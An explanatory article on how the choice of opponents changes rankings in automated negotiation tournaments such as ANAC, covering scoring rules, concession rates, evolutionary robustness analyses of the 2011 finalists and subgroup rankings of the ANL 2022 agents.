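# How the Choice of Opponents Changes Negotiation Tournament Rankings, and What That Means for Measuring Cooperation in AI Agents

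## How a negotiation tournament is run and scored

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that bargain. Such a program, called a negotiating agent, exchanges offers with another party over a price, a supply contract or the division of some goods, and tries to get a deal that suits its owner. Researchers often compare agents in round-robin tournaments, in which every agent negotiates with every other agent. The organisers then rank the agents by their average results. An agent's opponent pool is the set of agents against which it earns its score.

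An agent's place in that ranking depends on how it bargains and on which other agents entered. This is fine in a competition, where the aim is to find a winner among the entrants. It matters when people use the ranking to predict how the agent will do against an opponent it has never met, or to measure how cooperative it is. It is tempting to use rankings in both ways, whether the agents are the hand-written programs that have competed since 2010 or the language models that now bargain in similar tournaments.

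### A single negotiation

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the rulebook for the latest edition of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), gives the example of Anna and Bart, who own a basket of apples, bananas and cherries and have to divide it. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. The rulebook gives no numbers, so suppose Anna values all the cherries at 0.6, all the apples at 0.3 and all the bananas at 0.1, while Bart values the bananas at 0.6, the apples at 0.3 and the cherries at 0.1. Half the apples are worth half as much.

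Each set of numbers defines a utility function, a rule that gives every possible deal a value, here between 0 and 1. A deal settles several issues (here, who gets each fruit). Each party attaches a weight to each issue, and the utility of the deal is the weighted sum of how well the issues turned out for that party. Most ANAC editions have used this additive form. Tournament scenarios are much larger than the fruit example. For the 2022 edition, the organisers generated them at random, with four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals, according to *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of those organisers.

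Utility functions are normally private, so an agent has to guess the other side's from the offers it receives. The usual method is to count how often the other side asks for each item. If Bart keeps asking for bananas, he probably values them.

The two agents bargain under the alternating-offers protocol. One opens with a complete proposal, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one of them accepts or leaves, or the deadline arrives. The deadline was 60 seconds in 2022 and a fixed number of rounds, known to both agents, in 2026. If there is no deal, each agent gets its reservation value, the utility of having no agreement. This was 0 for every agent in 2022. In 2026 it could differ between the two agents, and neither knew the other's.

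Most of the pressure to concede comes from the deadline. In the last round, an offer worth 0.3 is still better than a reservation value of 0, so an agent that has refused to concede until then can leave its opponent to choose between a poor deal and none. A hardliner is an agent that concedes little and risks ending with nothing. A conceder concedes readily and nearly always gets a deal. A hardliner does very well against a conceder but may well get nothing against another hardliner, which is the basic reason the opponent pool matters.

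### ANAC and what its agents know about each other

ANAC has run every year since 2010 and, according to ANAC (2026), will hold its eighteenth edition in Kyoto in 2027. It began as a joint project of Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015), an account by its organisers, reports 7 teams in the first year and 24 by 2015. ANAC has since gained other leagues, including ones for supply chains and for bargaining with humans. In the main league, now called the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), programs still negotiate against each other.

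ANAC's organisers change the task nearly every year. They made deals lose value over time in 2011, added reservation values in 2012, introduced outcome spaces of around 10^30 possible deals in 2014, and moved to negotiations among more than two parties in 2015. Winning ANAC has therefore meant something different from year to year, regardless of who the opponents were.

The rules on memory matter most for the question of unfamiliar opponents, and Renting describes how they changed. In the first three editions, agents could carry nothing from one session to the next. In 2013 agents could store information, but their opponents were anonymous, so an agent could learn about the field in general but could not recognise individual opponents. The organisers withdrew the option in 2014 and brought back a narrow version in 2017 and 2018, when an agent met the same opponent on the same scenario six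 times.

Agents had full memory again in 2021, but the rules for saving data were so complicated that only eight teams entered and only two of their agents learned anything between sessions. Under the simpler 2022 rules, each agent received its opponent's name, could save any files, and met every other agent 50 times in sequence, with a new random scenario each time. A good average score in 2022 therefore reflects both skill at first encounters and skill at exploiting or accommodating a known opponent.

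In 2024 the organisers changed a different part of what agents knew by letting each agent see its opponent's utility function, but not the opponent's reservation value.

The 2026 edition went back to sessions without memory. Agents met the same opponents repeatedly but could save nothing in between. The organisers set deception as the challenge, and the score had two parts. The first is the agent's normalised advantage, its gain over having no deal as a fraction of the largest gain possible:

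advantage of A = (utility of the outcome to A − A's reservation value) / (A's highest possible utility − A's reservation value)

The second part of the score is a share of one extra point. Each agent submits an estimate of the other's utility function, and the organisers compare the estimate with the true function using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rank all deals in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. They rescale this to run from 0 to 1 and call it τ. Agent A receives τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)), where τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B. If Anna's estimate of Bart has a correlation of 0.6, her τ is 0.8. If Bart's estimate of her is no better than chance, his τ is 0.5 and she receives about 0.62 of the point. If she has misled him so much that his estimate has a correlation of −0.6, his τ is 0.2 and she receives 0.8.

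The two agents divide the extra point between them, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Under the rules as written, they divide it even when they fail to agree. This scoring penalizes an agent that honestly reveals its preferences to try to find a deal good for both. The 2026 ranking is about as poor a measure of cooperativeness as any ANAC has produced.

Memory rules restrict what an agent knows but do much less to restrict what its designer knows. Entrants in 2026 could upload new versions until the deadline and watch a running leaderboard. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), the leaderboard covered 40 agents, eight scenarios and 25,600 negotiations when ANAC froze it, and 32 agents were due to run in the official competition. Designers could also test their agents at home against example agents and a large library of older ones, according to ANAC's *ANL 2026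 League Tutorial*. ANAC publishes its entrants' code, and *ANAC Competition*, part of the documentation for the NegMAS software that ANAC runs on, lists reusable agents from nearly every edition. An opponent can therefore be new to the agent in every session even though the designer has spent weeks tuning against it or its close relatives. Strictly unseen counterparties, which neither the agent nor its designer has met, are rarer in these tournaments than the rules suggest.

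### The tournament score

In an ordinary tournament, without the deception point, an agent's score is a plain average of its results, which Renting describes as the standard approach in earlier editions of the league. Write U(a, b) for the mean utility that agent a gets in its sessions with opponent b, over all scenarios and repetitions. With n opponents in the pool,

score(a) = (1/n) × Σ U(a, b), summed over every opponent b in the pool.

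Now pick an opponent B at random, each with probability 1/n. The utility that a can expect is

E[U(a, B)] = Σ (1/n) × U(a, b) = score(a).

The score is thus a forecast, and an exact one, for an agent whose next counterparty comes out of a hat containing the tournament's entrants, one ticket each. (Whether the agent's own name goes into the hat varies. The 2022 organisers left out self-play, meaning negotiation between two copies of the same agent. The 25,600 practice negotiations of 2026 equal 40 × 40 × 8 × 2, which would fit a schedule that included it.)

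There is no particular reason to expect a tournament's entrants to resemble the opponents an agent would meet elsewhere. Students and researchers wrote them to win under that year's rules. Many entrants also come from the same few institutions. Of the 19 agents that competed in 2022, six came from Bar-Ilan University and six from the College of Management Academic Studies, both in Israel. If classmates tend to use similar tactics, drawing opponents uniformly from the entrants will select some bargaining styles more often than others.

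An invented example shows how much the mix of opponents can matter. Agent H scores 0.9 against conceders and 0.1 against hardliners. Agent F is more flexible and scores 0.6 and 0.3. In a pool of five conceders and five hardliners, H averages 0.50 and F averages 0.45, so H ranks higher. With two conceders and eight hardliners, H averages 0.26 and F averages 0.36. The order flips once conceders fall below 40 percent of the pool, though neither agent has changed. Rankings also depend on the pool in real tournaments, as the 2022 organisers found when they ranked their agents in every possible group.

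One partial remedy is to keep the whole payoff table, which lists every U(a, b), and replace the equal weights with better ones. Someone who expects to meet mostly hardliners can weight those columns more heavily. Renting and others go further and reweight the same results by asking which agents would remain in use if everyone could choose freely among them. But reweighting only works for opponents already in the table. Any forecast about an unseen opponent has to assume that it will behave like one of them.

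### Deals made and value per deal

Since a score averages successes with failures, it helps to take it apart. The agreement rate is the share of an agent's negotiations that end in a deal. Utility-under-agreement is the agent's average utility counting only those negotiations. When the reservation value is 0, the two multiply to give the agent's individual utility, its average over all sessions:

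individual utility = agreement rate × utility-under-agreement.

With a reservation value of 0, a hardliner that reaches a deal in 60 percent of its sessions and scores 0.9 on each deal averages 0.54 across all sessions. A conceder that always reaches a deal and scores 0.54 on each one has the same average, even though the two are very different to bargain with. A reservation value r above 0 adds r times the share of failed negotiations to an agent's average.

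Neither agreement rate nor utility-under-agreement means much alone. An agent can reach a 100 percent agreement rate by accepting the first offer it gets, provided its opponents make offers. It can push its utility-under-agreement close to 1 by demanding nearly everything and never conceding, since the average then includes only deals with opponents who gave in.

Utility-under-agreement can rise even when an agent does worse overall. Suppose an agent meets two opponents equally often, a conceder that lets it have 0.9 and a hardliner that never leaves it more than 0.3. If it accepts both deals, its agreement rate is 100 percent, and its utility-under-agreement and individual utility are both 0.6. If it refuses the hardliner's terms, its utility-under-agreement rises to 0.9 because the average no longer includes the bad deal, but its agreement rate falls to 50 percent and its individual utility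 to 0.45. Changing the pool of opponents also changes both components, often in opposite directions for different agents, so splitting the score makes its dependence on opponents easier to see but does not remove it.

### What "cooperative" could mean

One could measure an agent's cooperation by its agreement rate, by social welfare (the sum of the two parties' utilities), or by how good its deals were compared with the deals that were possible. ANAC has often given a separate prize for social welfare. Renting describes maximising individual utility as selfish and says that maximising social welfare could be considered social. Four ways of dividing Anna and Bart's basket show where these measures differ.

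| Deal | Anna | Bart | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gets cherries and apples, Bart gets bananas | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Anna gets cherries, Bart gets bananas, they halve the apples | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| They halve everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Anna gets everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A deal lies on the Pareto frontier if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Halving everything fails this test because trading Anna's bananas for Bart's cherries would help both. The other three deals pass, including the one in which Anna takes the whole basket. Being on the frontier means only that a deal wastes nothing, however unevenly it divides the goods.

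The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the point on the frontier that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. With both reservation values at 0, it is the deal that halves the apples. If Anna had a fallback worth 0.3, the solution would shift to the first row, where she gets all the apples, because she and Bart would then each gain 0.6. Closeness to the Nash solution therefore measures balance given the parties' bargaining power, which is a somewhat weaker standard than fairness.

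ANAC has used this standard alongside individual results, and the two can produce different rankings. In the 2024 final, ANAC (2024) ranked the same ten agents by individual advantage and by "Nash optimality". The agent Shochan came first on both lists. CARCAgent came second on Nash optimality, nearly matching Shochan with a score of 0.881 to 0.885, but eighth on individual advantage, with 0.313 to Shochan's 0.405.

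All of these measures describe outcomes, but in ordinary speech a cooperative person is someone willing to leave the other party value they could have taken themselves. The ability to find joint gains and the willingness to share them are therefore two separate things to measure.

An example in the rulebook shows that a deal can capture all the joint gains without dividing them evenly. Anna knows that Bart loves bananas. She pretends to love them too, then gives them up as a supposed compromise and gets the cherries and the apples. This deal, shown in the first row of the table, lies on the Pareto frontier, and its social welfare of 1.50 is the highest the basket allows. Even its Nash product is within a few hundredths of the best. Anna has found every joint gain and used the same knowledge to keep as much of it as she could. Two agents that halve everything split the value perfectly evenly,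 but the total is smaller than it needs to be.

Measuring willingness to cooperate would require different evidence. A concession to a hardliner just before the deadline is weak evidence, because a purely selfish agent would also accept 0.3 rather than get nothing. The informative sessions are those in which the opponent would have settled for less. If an agent could have had 0.9 but agreed to 0.75, leaving more for the other side, it either chose to share or failed to notice its advantage. Telling these apart requires a further test of how well the agent understood its opponent. A tournament average combines these sessions with all the others, in proportions that depend on which agents enter.

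Whether generosity lowers an agent's score also depends on which other agents enter. Baarslag and colleagues concluded from ANAC's first years that it "does not pay to be too nice", because uncooperative agents exploit nice ones. That is good evidence about pools of agents whose designers were competing for prize money. The same nice agents could have finished higher in a pool with fewer exploiters.

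## ANAC 2011: the winning agents and the robust agents

First place in the second ANAC, held in May 2011, depended heavily on which agents were competing. HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, won the final, and Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, was a close second. In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) calculated how the finalists' strategies would have scored in thousands of other line-ups, and found Gahboninho the more robust of the two. The paper's authors include organisers of the competition and designers of three other finalists.

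Eighteen teams from seven institutes entered. In the qualifying round, every agent negotiated with every other agent on 18 scenarios, one from each team, with three minutes per session. The best eight agents advanced to the final. Their designers received the full qualifying results and had two weeks to revise the agents. The final used eight scenarios that the finalists submitted. The organisers later repeated the whole final 30 times to get more reliable scores.

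HardHeaded lowers its demands over time along a curve that its designers tuned in advance. Among offers equally good for itself, it picks the one its opponent seems to like best. Gahboninho tests its opponent at the start of each session. It then gives up almost nothing if the opponent concedes or adapts, but yields if the opponent is stubborn, to avoid losing the deal.

Gahboninho won the qualifying round easily, scoring 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708, but lost the final to HardHeaded, 0.740 to 0.749. Baarslag and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the ten eliminated agents were weaker and Gahboninho had done especially well against them. The scenarios also changed between the rounds, and the teams may have changed their agents, so the reversal alone does not show that the change in opponents caused it.

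The payoff table for the final is better evidence. Against the six opponents they had in common, Gahboninho averaged 0.767 and HardHeaded 0.756. HardHeaded won because of the sessions between the two, in which it averaged 0.706 and Gahboninho 0.574. The organisers did not count self-play, so HardHeaded's score, unlike Gahboninho's, included no sessions against HardHeaded. If they had counted it, Gahboninho would have come first with 0.736 and HardHeaded second with 0.727.

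The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking. In six of the eight, the worst finalist got at least 80 percent of the best one's score. In the other two, Nice or Die and Energy, the parties' interests were sharply opposed. Nice or Die has only three possible deals: one gives each party 0.3, and the other two give one party 1 and the other 0.16. ValueModelAgent never accepts less than 0.7, which rules out the even deal. It averaged 0.137 in Nice or Die and 0.037 in Energy, and finished last overall. Without those two scenarios, it would have come second, with 0.793 to HardHeaded's 0.797.

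### How much each finalist conceded

To compare bargaining styles, Baarslag and colleagues ran each finalist against two simple benchmark programs. Hardliner proposes the deal that is best for itself throughout the negotiation. Conceder Linear starts with the same demand and lowers it steadily until the deadline. Neither reacts to its opponent, so the results are easier to attribute to the finalist.

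The authors measured how far an agent moved during a session with a concession rate. Let m be the lowest utility the agent asked for itself in any of its offers, and f the utility it would get from its opponent's favourite deal. Then

concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − f), up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that only offers its own best deal has a rate of 0, and one that offers the opponent's favourite deal has a rate of 1. In Nice or Die, f is 0.16, so an agent that at some point proposes the even deal, worth 0.3 to it, has a rate of 0.7 / 0.84, or about 0.83. The rate can be calculated even when a session ends without a deal, unlike the utility of the final deal.

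| Finalist | Score in the final | Concession rate against Conceder Linear | Concession rate against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.419 | 0.987 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.141 | 0.642 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.169 | 0.876 |
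| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.239 | 0.667 |

(The differences between fourth and seventh place are not statistically significant.)

All eight finalists were fairly competitive against Conceder Linear. The paper divides them into two groups by how much they conceded to Hardliner. TheNegotiator, Nice Tit-for-Tat, Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011 are the "nicer" agents, with concession rates of at least 0.876. HardHeaded, BRAMAgent, ValueModelAgent and AgentK2 are the more competitive ones, with rates of 0.667 or less.

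"Nicer" doesn't fit some of these agents well. TheNegotiator conceded almost nothing to the soft opponent and everything to the tough one, which is closer to bullying. IAMhaggler2011 was the only finalist that conceded much to an opponent that was already conceding, and it may have done so only to settle quickly. It predicts its opponent's future offers and works out when it is best to settle, and it had the highest scores in the two scenarios where deals lost value fastest.

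A large gap between an agent's two rates does not show that it adapts to its opponent, either. TheNegotiator has the largest gap, but it does not model its opponent; it lowers its demands as time runs out. A session with Hardliner lasts until the deadline, by which time TheNegotiator has given up everything, while Conceder Linear makes acceptable offers long before then.

Among the eight finalists and five benchmark programs, agents that conceded less to Conceder Linear got higher utility, and the concession rate accounted for 86 percent of the variation. Against Hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to do better, because an agent that refuses to give in gets no deal, but the rate accounted for only 20 percent of the variation. According to the paper, the rate covers the offers an agent makes but not its rule for accepting offers, which matters more when talks are close to failing.

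In a tournament, giving in to a hardliner has another drawback. The agent gets a little utility instead of none, but it gives a rival a very good result. An agent may therefore rank higher by refusing a deal that its owner would want it to take.

### Following the switches

The second part of the analysis examines what would happen if entrants could drop their own strategy and adopt a rival's. Running the missing self-play sessions completed a payoff table for all eight strategies. Since a tournament score is an average over opponents, the table's 64 numbers were enough to compute the scores in all 6,435 possible line-ups of eight agents. Part of the table is below. Each number is the average utility of the agent named on the left.

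| | against Gahboninho | against HardHeaded | against IAMhaggler2011 | against Nice Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.713 | 0.574 | 0.912 | 0.728 |
| HardHeaded | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.913 | 0.764 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.718 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.836 | 0.634 |

Suppose all eight entrants use Gahboninho, so that each scores 0.713. An entrant that switched to HardHeaded would drop to 0.706, but one that switched to Nice Tit-for-Tat would rise to 0.716, the most that any strategy earns against Gahboninho, so one entrant makes that switch. The seven remaining Gahboninho agents each score 0.713 against the other six and 0.728 against Nice Tit-for-Tat, for an average of (6 × 0.713 + 0.728) / 7, or 0.715. If another of them switched to Nice Tit-for-Tat, it would get only 0.704, because two copies of Nice Tit-for-Tat bargain badly with each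 other. If it switched to HardHeaded, it would get 0.714. No entrant can gain by switching, so the process stops.

Every line-up went through the same procedure. Each step found the single agent that would gain most by switching, made the switch, and recalculated. Gains that were not statistically significant over the 30 repetitions did not count. A line-up from which no agent gains by switching alone is an empirical Nash equilibrium. Some paths never reach one and instead loop, which is called a best reply cycle.

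A loop is easiest to see when only two parties each choose an agent to negotiate for them (a meta-game). AgentK2 is the best choice against Nice Tit-for-Tat, scoring 0.793. Gahboninho is the best choice against AgentK2, scoring 0.744, and Nice Tit-for-Tat is the best choice against Gahboninho, so one party can always do better by switching agents. Every starting pair of agents leads into this loop. HardHeaded is not part of it, even though it outscored each of the other finalists head to head.

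The basin of attraction of an equilibrium or loop is the share of starting line-ups that lead to it. Baarslag and colleagues regard a strategy as robust if it survives in an equilibrium or loop with a large basin. When they limited eight-agent tournaments to the top three strategies, 92 percent of line-ups led to eight copies of Gahboninho. The other 8 percent led to six copies of HardHeaded and two of IAMhaggler2011.

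With all eight strategies available, 37 percent of line-ups led to the mix in the example, seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit-for-Tat. The remaining 63 percent led into a loop, and HardHeaded had the highest score in every line-up in that loop. But its success depends on other agents conceding. In Energy, every path ends with seven copies of Gahboninho and one of HardHeaded. HardHeaded wins that tournament, but no other entrant would want to switch to it, because two copies of HardHeaded never reach a deal there and both get zero.

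From these results, the paper concludes that the most adaptive strategies were robust across opponents but did not necessarily win. The evidence comes largely from one agent, Gahboninho. IAMhaggler2011, another highly adaptive agent, finished third with a score of 0.686. It did best in the switching analysis in Grocery, a scenario where most possible deals are poor and agents have to search for good ones. There, 54 percent of line-ups led to eight copies of IAMhaggler2011. ValueModelAgent also learned about its opponents but came last, so adapting did not guarantee success.

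A robust strategy is not necessarily a cooperative one. Two copies of IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.776 each, the best self-play result of any finalist and well above Gahboninho's 0.713. A pool made up entirely of IAMhaggler2011 would be good for everyone in it, but it would not last, because an entrant that switched to HardHeaded would get 0.913 and leave each of its opponents with 0.611. The total value of a negotiation would barely fall, from 1.55 to 1.52, so the switch would mostly move value from the opponent to the entrant. Gahboninho is much harder to exploit in this way and exploits IAMhaggler2011 almost as thoroughly as HardHeaded does, and the analysis favors both traits.

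### Changing the rules for switching

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies through Multiagent Learning in Repeated Negotiation Games*, objected to two of the procedure's assumptions. The procedure assumes that an agent knows the whole payoff table, which it needs to find the best switch but may not have in advance. The procedure also assumes that only one agent switches at a time, when in practice several might change strategy at once, for different reasons.

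They proposed that agents should negotiate repeatedly and learn which strategy to use. They argued that this gives a more realistic and finer-grained comparison than following single switches. No agent sees the payoff table beforehand, and each can follow any rational learning method. A strategy is robust if agents end up choosing it. This test is more demanding in one respect, because agents have to discover a strategy's advantages for themselves. They could easily miss a gain of 0.003, like the one that brought Nice Tit-for-Tat into the example above.

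*Improved EGT-based Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies in Multi-agent Systems*, by Song, Hao and colleagues, tested a smaller change. They kept the payoff table but dropped the rule that only the agent with the most to gain may switch. Any agent could make its own best switch, so one line-up could lead to several others. They used software to check every path. They studied six leading agents: Gahboninho, HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 from 2011, and AgentLG, CUHKAgent and OMACAgent from 2012.

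The new rule made little difference to which strategies survived. In tournaments of six, the original rule produced a loop of 4 line-ups and the new rule produced a connected set of 15, but both contained the same four strategies: Gahboninho, IAMhaggler2011, AgentLG and CUHKAgent. With ten agents, both rules led from every starting point to three copies of Gahboninho and seven of AgentLG. With twenty agents, both led to six copies of Gahboninho and fourteen of AgentLG.

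The number of agents mattered more. IAMhaggler2011 was among the most robust strategies when there were two or six agents, but the least robust of the six strategies when there were ten or twenty. Gahboninho tied for last place when there were two agents and for first when there were six or more. HardHeaded did not survive in any of these settings.

Song and colleagues' results also show how the 2011 agents did against newcomers that their designers could not have known. Based on the payoff table, an ordinary round-robin tournament among the six agents would put CUHKAgent first with 0.669, HardHeaded fourth with 0.628 and Gahboninho fifth with 0.611. HardHeaded would again finish ahead of Gahboninho, as it did in the 2011 final, but both would be behind all three newcomers. Despite its low score, Gahboninho survived in the larger tournaments. It gets 0.580 against AgentLG, slightly more than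 AgentLG gets against itself, which is enough to keep a few copies in a pool where AgentLG is the most common opponent.

Chen, Hao and colleagues, in *Spatial evolutionary game-theoretic perspective on agent-based complex negotiations*, went further and let all agents switch strategies at the same time. They placed 900 agents on a grid, 100 using each of nine strategies. Each agent bargained with its six neighbours. It then copied the strategy of the highest-scoring neighbour unless its own score was higher, so it didn't need to know the whole payoff table.

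Averaged over 10,000 runs, a strategy called Meta-Agent took over more than 96 percent of the grid. Small groups using Gahboninho and AgentLG also survived. CUHKAgent, the best of the nine in competitions, died out. When agents also bargained with their neighbours' neighbours, only Meta-Agent and Gahboninho survived, and when every agent bargained with every other, only Meta-Agent survived.

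## ANL 2022: ranking the agents in every possible group

The 2011 analysis changed the pool by letting entrants adopt each other's strategies. Renting used a simpler method, leaving out some of the 19 agents of ANL 2022, and ranked the members of all 524,268 possible groups of two or more agents. Every agent came first in at least one group, including the agent that finished last in the full tournament.

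Once each pair of agents had met 50 times, the organisers erased the agents' memories and ran the tournament again with the two utility functions swapped, so that neither side benefited from having more favourable preferences. They ran the whole procedure five times for the competition, for a total of 85,500 negotiations. For the later analysis, Renting ran it 25 times, so each pair's average result is based on 2,500 negotiations.

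ANL 2022 had two prizes, one for individual utility and one for social welfare, which ANAC has scored since 2014 (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022, *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*). DreamTeam109Agent, from the College of Management Academic Studies, won both (ANAC, 2022). It narrowly beat ChargingBoul on individual utility, by 0.725 to 0.724, and Agent007 on social welfare, by 1.460 to 1.456 (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023, *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition*).

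Both results depended on a faulty opponent, LuckyAgent2022, which had a bug in its learning mechanism and reached a deal in only 34 percent of its negotiations. After the agent's developers fixed the bug and Renting reran the tournament, ChargingBoul came first on individual utility (0.739) and DreamTeam109Agent came third (0.721). On social welfare, Agent007 came first (1.511) and DreamTeam109Agent came fourth (1.461).

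DreamTeam109Agent's scores barely changed, but its rivals' scores rose, probably because they could now make deals with LuckyAgent2022. The rerun also used new random scenarios and more repetitions. These changes could easily explain the loss of a 0.001 lead, but are less likely to explain the new 0.05 gap in social welfare.

The table shows eight of the 19 agents in the rerun, with the number of groups each one won. Counts above 1,000 are rounded.

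| Agent (rank on individual utility) | Individual utility | Opponents' utility | Agreement rate | Groups won on individual utility | Groups won on social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul (1) | 0.739 | 0.696 | 0.891 | 179,000 | 14,000 |
| DreamTeam109Agent (3) | 0.721 | 0.740 | 0.945 | 58,000 | 39,000 |
| Agent007 (8) | 0.660 | 0.851 | 0.990 | 2,000 | 184,000 |
| MiCROAgent (10) | 0.640 | 0.515 | 0.709 | 2,000 | 80 |
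| ProcrastinAgent (11) | 0.630 | 0.385 | 0.658 | 10,000 | 20 |
| AgentFish (16) | 0.590 | 0.911 | 0.997 | 443 | 127,000 |
| GEAAgent (18) | 0.577 | 0.705 | 0.814 | 50 | 476 |
| SmartAgent (19) | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.574 | 583 | 20 |

AgentFish and SmartAgent have similar individual utilities but bargain in opposite ways. AgentFish is a conceder that almost always gets a deal, with an average utility of 0.59 per deal for itself and 0.91 for its opponents. SmartAgent, a hardliner, fails to get a deal 43 percent of the time but averages 0.96 on the deals it makes.

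### What the half a million groups show

ChargingBoul won 68 percent of the groups it was in, or about a third of all groups, since each agent belongs to only half of them. It never finished lower than sixth. ChargingBoul, LuckyAgent2022, SuperAgent and DreamTeam109Agent together won 87 percent of all groups. The tournament was therefore good at identifying a set of strong agents, but which of them came first depended a lot on the other agents in the group. Renting concludes that winning was at least partly a matter of chance.

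Lower in the ranking, an agent's number of wins doesn't follow its rank. SmartAgent finished last overall but won 583 groups, while GEAAgent finished one place higher and won only 50. SmartAgent's average against a single opponent ranges from 0.181 to 0.994, so a few groups suit it almost perfectly. GEAAgent's ranges from 0.240 to 0.787, and it is rarely the best agent in a group. ProcrastinAgent, another hardliner, won about five times as many groups as any of the three agents ranked just above it.

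As in the 2011 analysis, Renting calculated all these results from one full tournament. The calculation for each group left out sessions that involved anyone outside it. This is valid only if agents bargain the same way regardless of who else is competing. Renting knew of no entrant that violated this condition, because the agents considered only their current opponent and their history with it.

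ChargingBoul's design fits that description. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) explains that after each session the agent calculates how late its opponent kept making new offers and how much those offers improved, then classifies the opponent as a hardliner, a conceder or a "Boulware" agent, which holds out until shortly before the deadline and then gives way. The next time they meet, ChargingBoul delays its own concessions to match a Boulware agent, or accepts a slightly lower minimum from a conceder. Neither the classification nor these adjustments depend on the other 17 agents.

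ChargingBoul's design took its opponents into account. It makes no extra last-minute concessions to hardliners, because Shymanski reasoned that in a tournament a failed negotiation hurts a hardliner more than it hurts ChargingBoul. Someone designing for different opponents might have chosen otherwise. Filtering the results afterwards leaves every agent as written for the 2022 competition, so it can't show how designers would have responded to a different set of opponents.

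Counting every group equally is also an assumption about opponents, equivalent to tossing a coin for each agent to decide whether it takes part. As a result, 83 percent of the groups contain between 7 and 12 of the 19 agents. If two more hardliners had entered, there would be about 2.1 million groups, and three quarters of them would include at least one of the two. ChargingBoul's 68 percent is therefore not the probability that it would win some future tournament. The groups also overlap heavily, and all of the rankings come from the same 342 averages, one for each agent against each of its 18 opponents.

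### Two pools with different winners

Five agents are enough to show how the winner can change. Each number below is the average utility of the agent named on the left.

| | against SmartAgent | against AgentFish | against Agent007 | against MiCRO | against ProcrastinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAgent | – | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.181 | 0.281 |
| AgentFish | 0.438 | – | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.389 |
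| Agent007 | 0.424 | 0.931 | – | 0.622 | 0.393 |
| MiCRO | 0.206 | 0.875 | 0.916 | – | 0.104 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.272 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.085 | – |

If only SmartAgent, AgentFish and Agent007 had entered, SmartAgent would have won with an average of 0.994, getting close to its best possible outcome against both opponents. Agent007 would have averaged 0.678 and AgentFish 0.542.

In the next group, MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent replace Agent007. MiCRO makes a small concession only when its opponent makes a new offer, so it stops conceding if its opponent stops making new offers. SmartAgent still scores 0.994 against AgentFish, but it scores poorly against the other two and averages 0.485. AgentFish wins with 0.514, followed by SmartAgent, ProcrastinAgent with 0.452 and MiCRO with 0.395.

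AgentFish wins here because it gets a deal with everyone, even on terrible terms, while hardliners often get nothing against each other. ProcrastinAgent gets the best possible deal for itself in its sessions with AgentFish, and AgentFish still averages 0.389. The random scenarios leave some overlap between the two sides' interests, so the best deal for one is usually worth something to the other.

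Social welfare changes even more. SmartAgent's negotiations have an average social welfare of 1.425 against AgentFish and Agent007, about the same as ChargingBoul's in the full tournament, but 0.470 against MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent. SmartAgent concedes little in either case, and it reaches deals with AgentFish and Agent007 because they concede. Social welfare depends on both agents in a negotiation, so an agent's average reflects its opponents' concessions as well as its own.

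A ranking on social welfare can make this worse. In a group of SmartAgent, MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent, SmartAgent's 0.470 is the highest score, so it would win a prize for social welfare. With AgentFish and Agent007, its 1.425 is the lowest of the three. (Eighteen of SmartAgent's 20 first places on social welfare are ties in groups of two, where both agents necessarily have the same score.)

### Separating the agent from its opponents

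To see why the order changes, it helps to split each entry in the payoff table into four parts:

U(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j)

Here m is the average of the whole table. The agent effect a(i) is how much more or less agent i gets for itself than the average. The opponent effect b(j) is how much more or less agents get than the average when they bargain with j, so it is high for a conceder and low for a hardliner. The interaction g(i, j) is what remains, and shows whether i does unusually well or badly against j in particular.

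Psychologists use the same equation to study relationships. In *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018) applied it to how much support family members feel they get from each other. One person may feel supported by everyone, another may support everyone, and two people may be unusually close.

For Renting's table, including the self-play sessions that the thesis added later, m is 0.648. SmartAgent's agent effect is −0.115 and AgentFish's opponent effect is +0.256, so without an interaction SmartAgent would get 0.789 against AgentFish. It gets 0.994, so the interaction is +0.205. MiCRO's opponent effect is −0.117, so without an interaction SmartAgent would get 0.416 against MiCRO. It gets 0.181, so the interaction is −0.235.

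If every agent in a pool also meets itself, the average score of agent i is

score(i) = m + a(i) + average of b(j) over the pool + average of g(i, j) over the pool.

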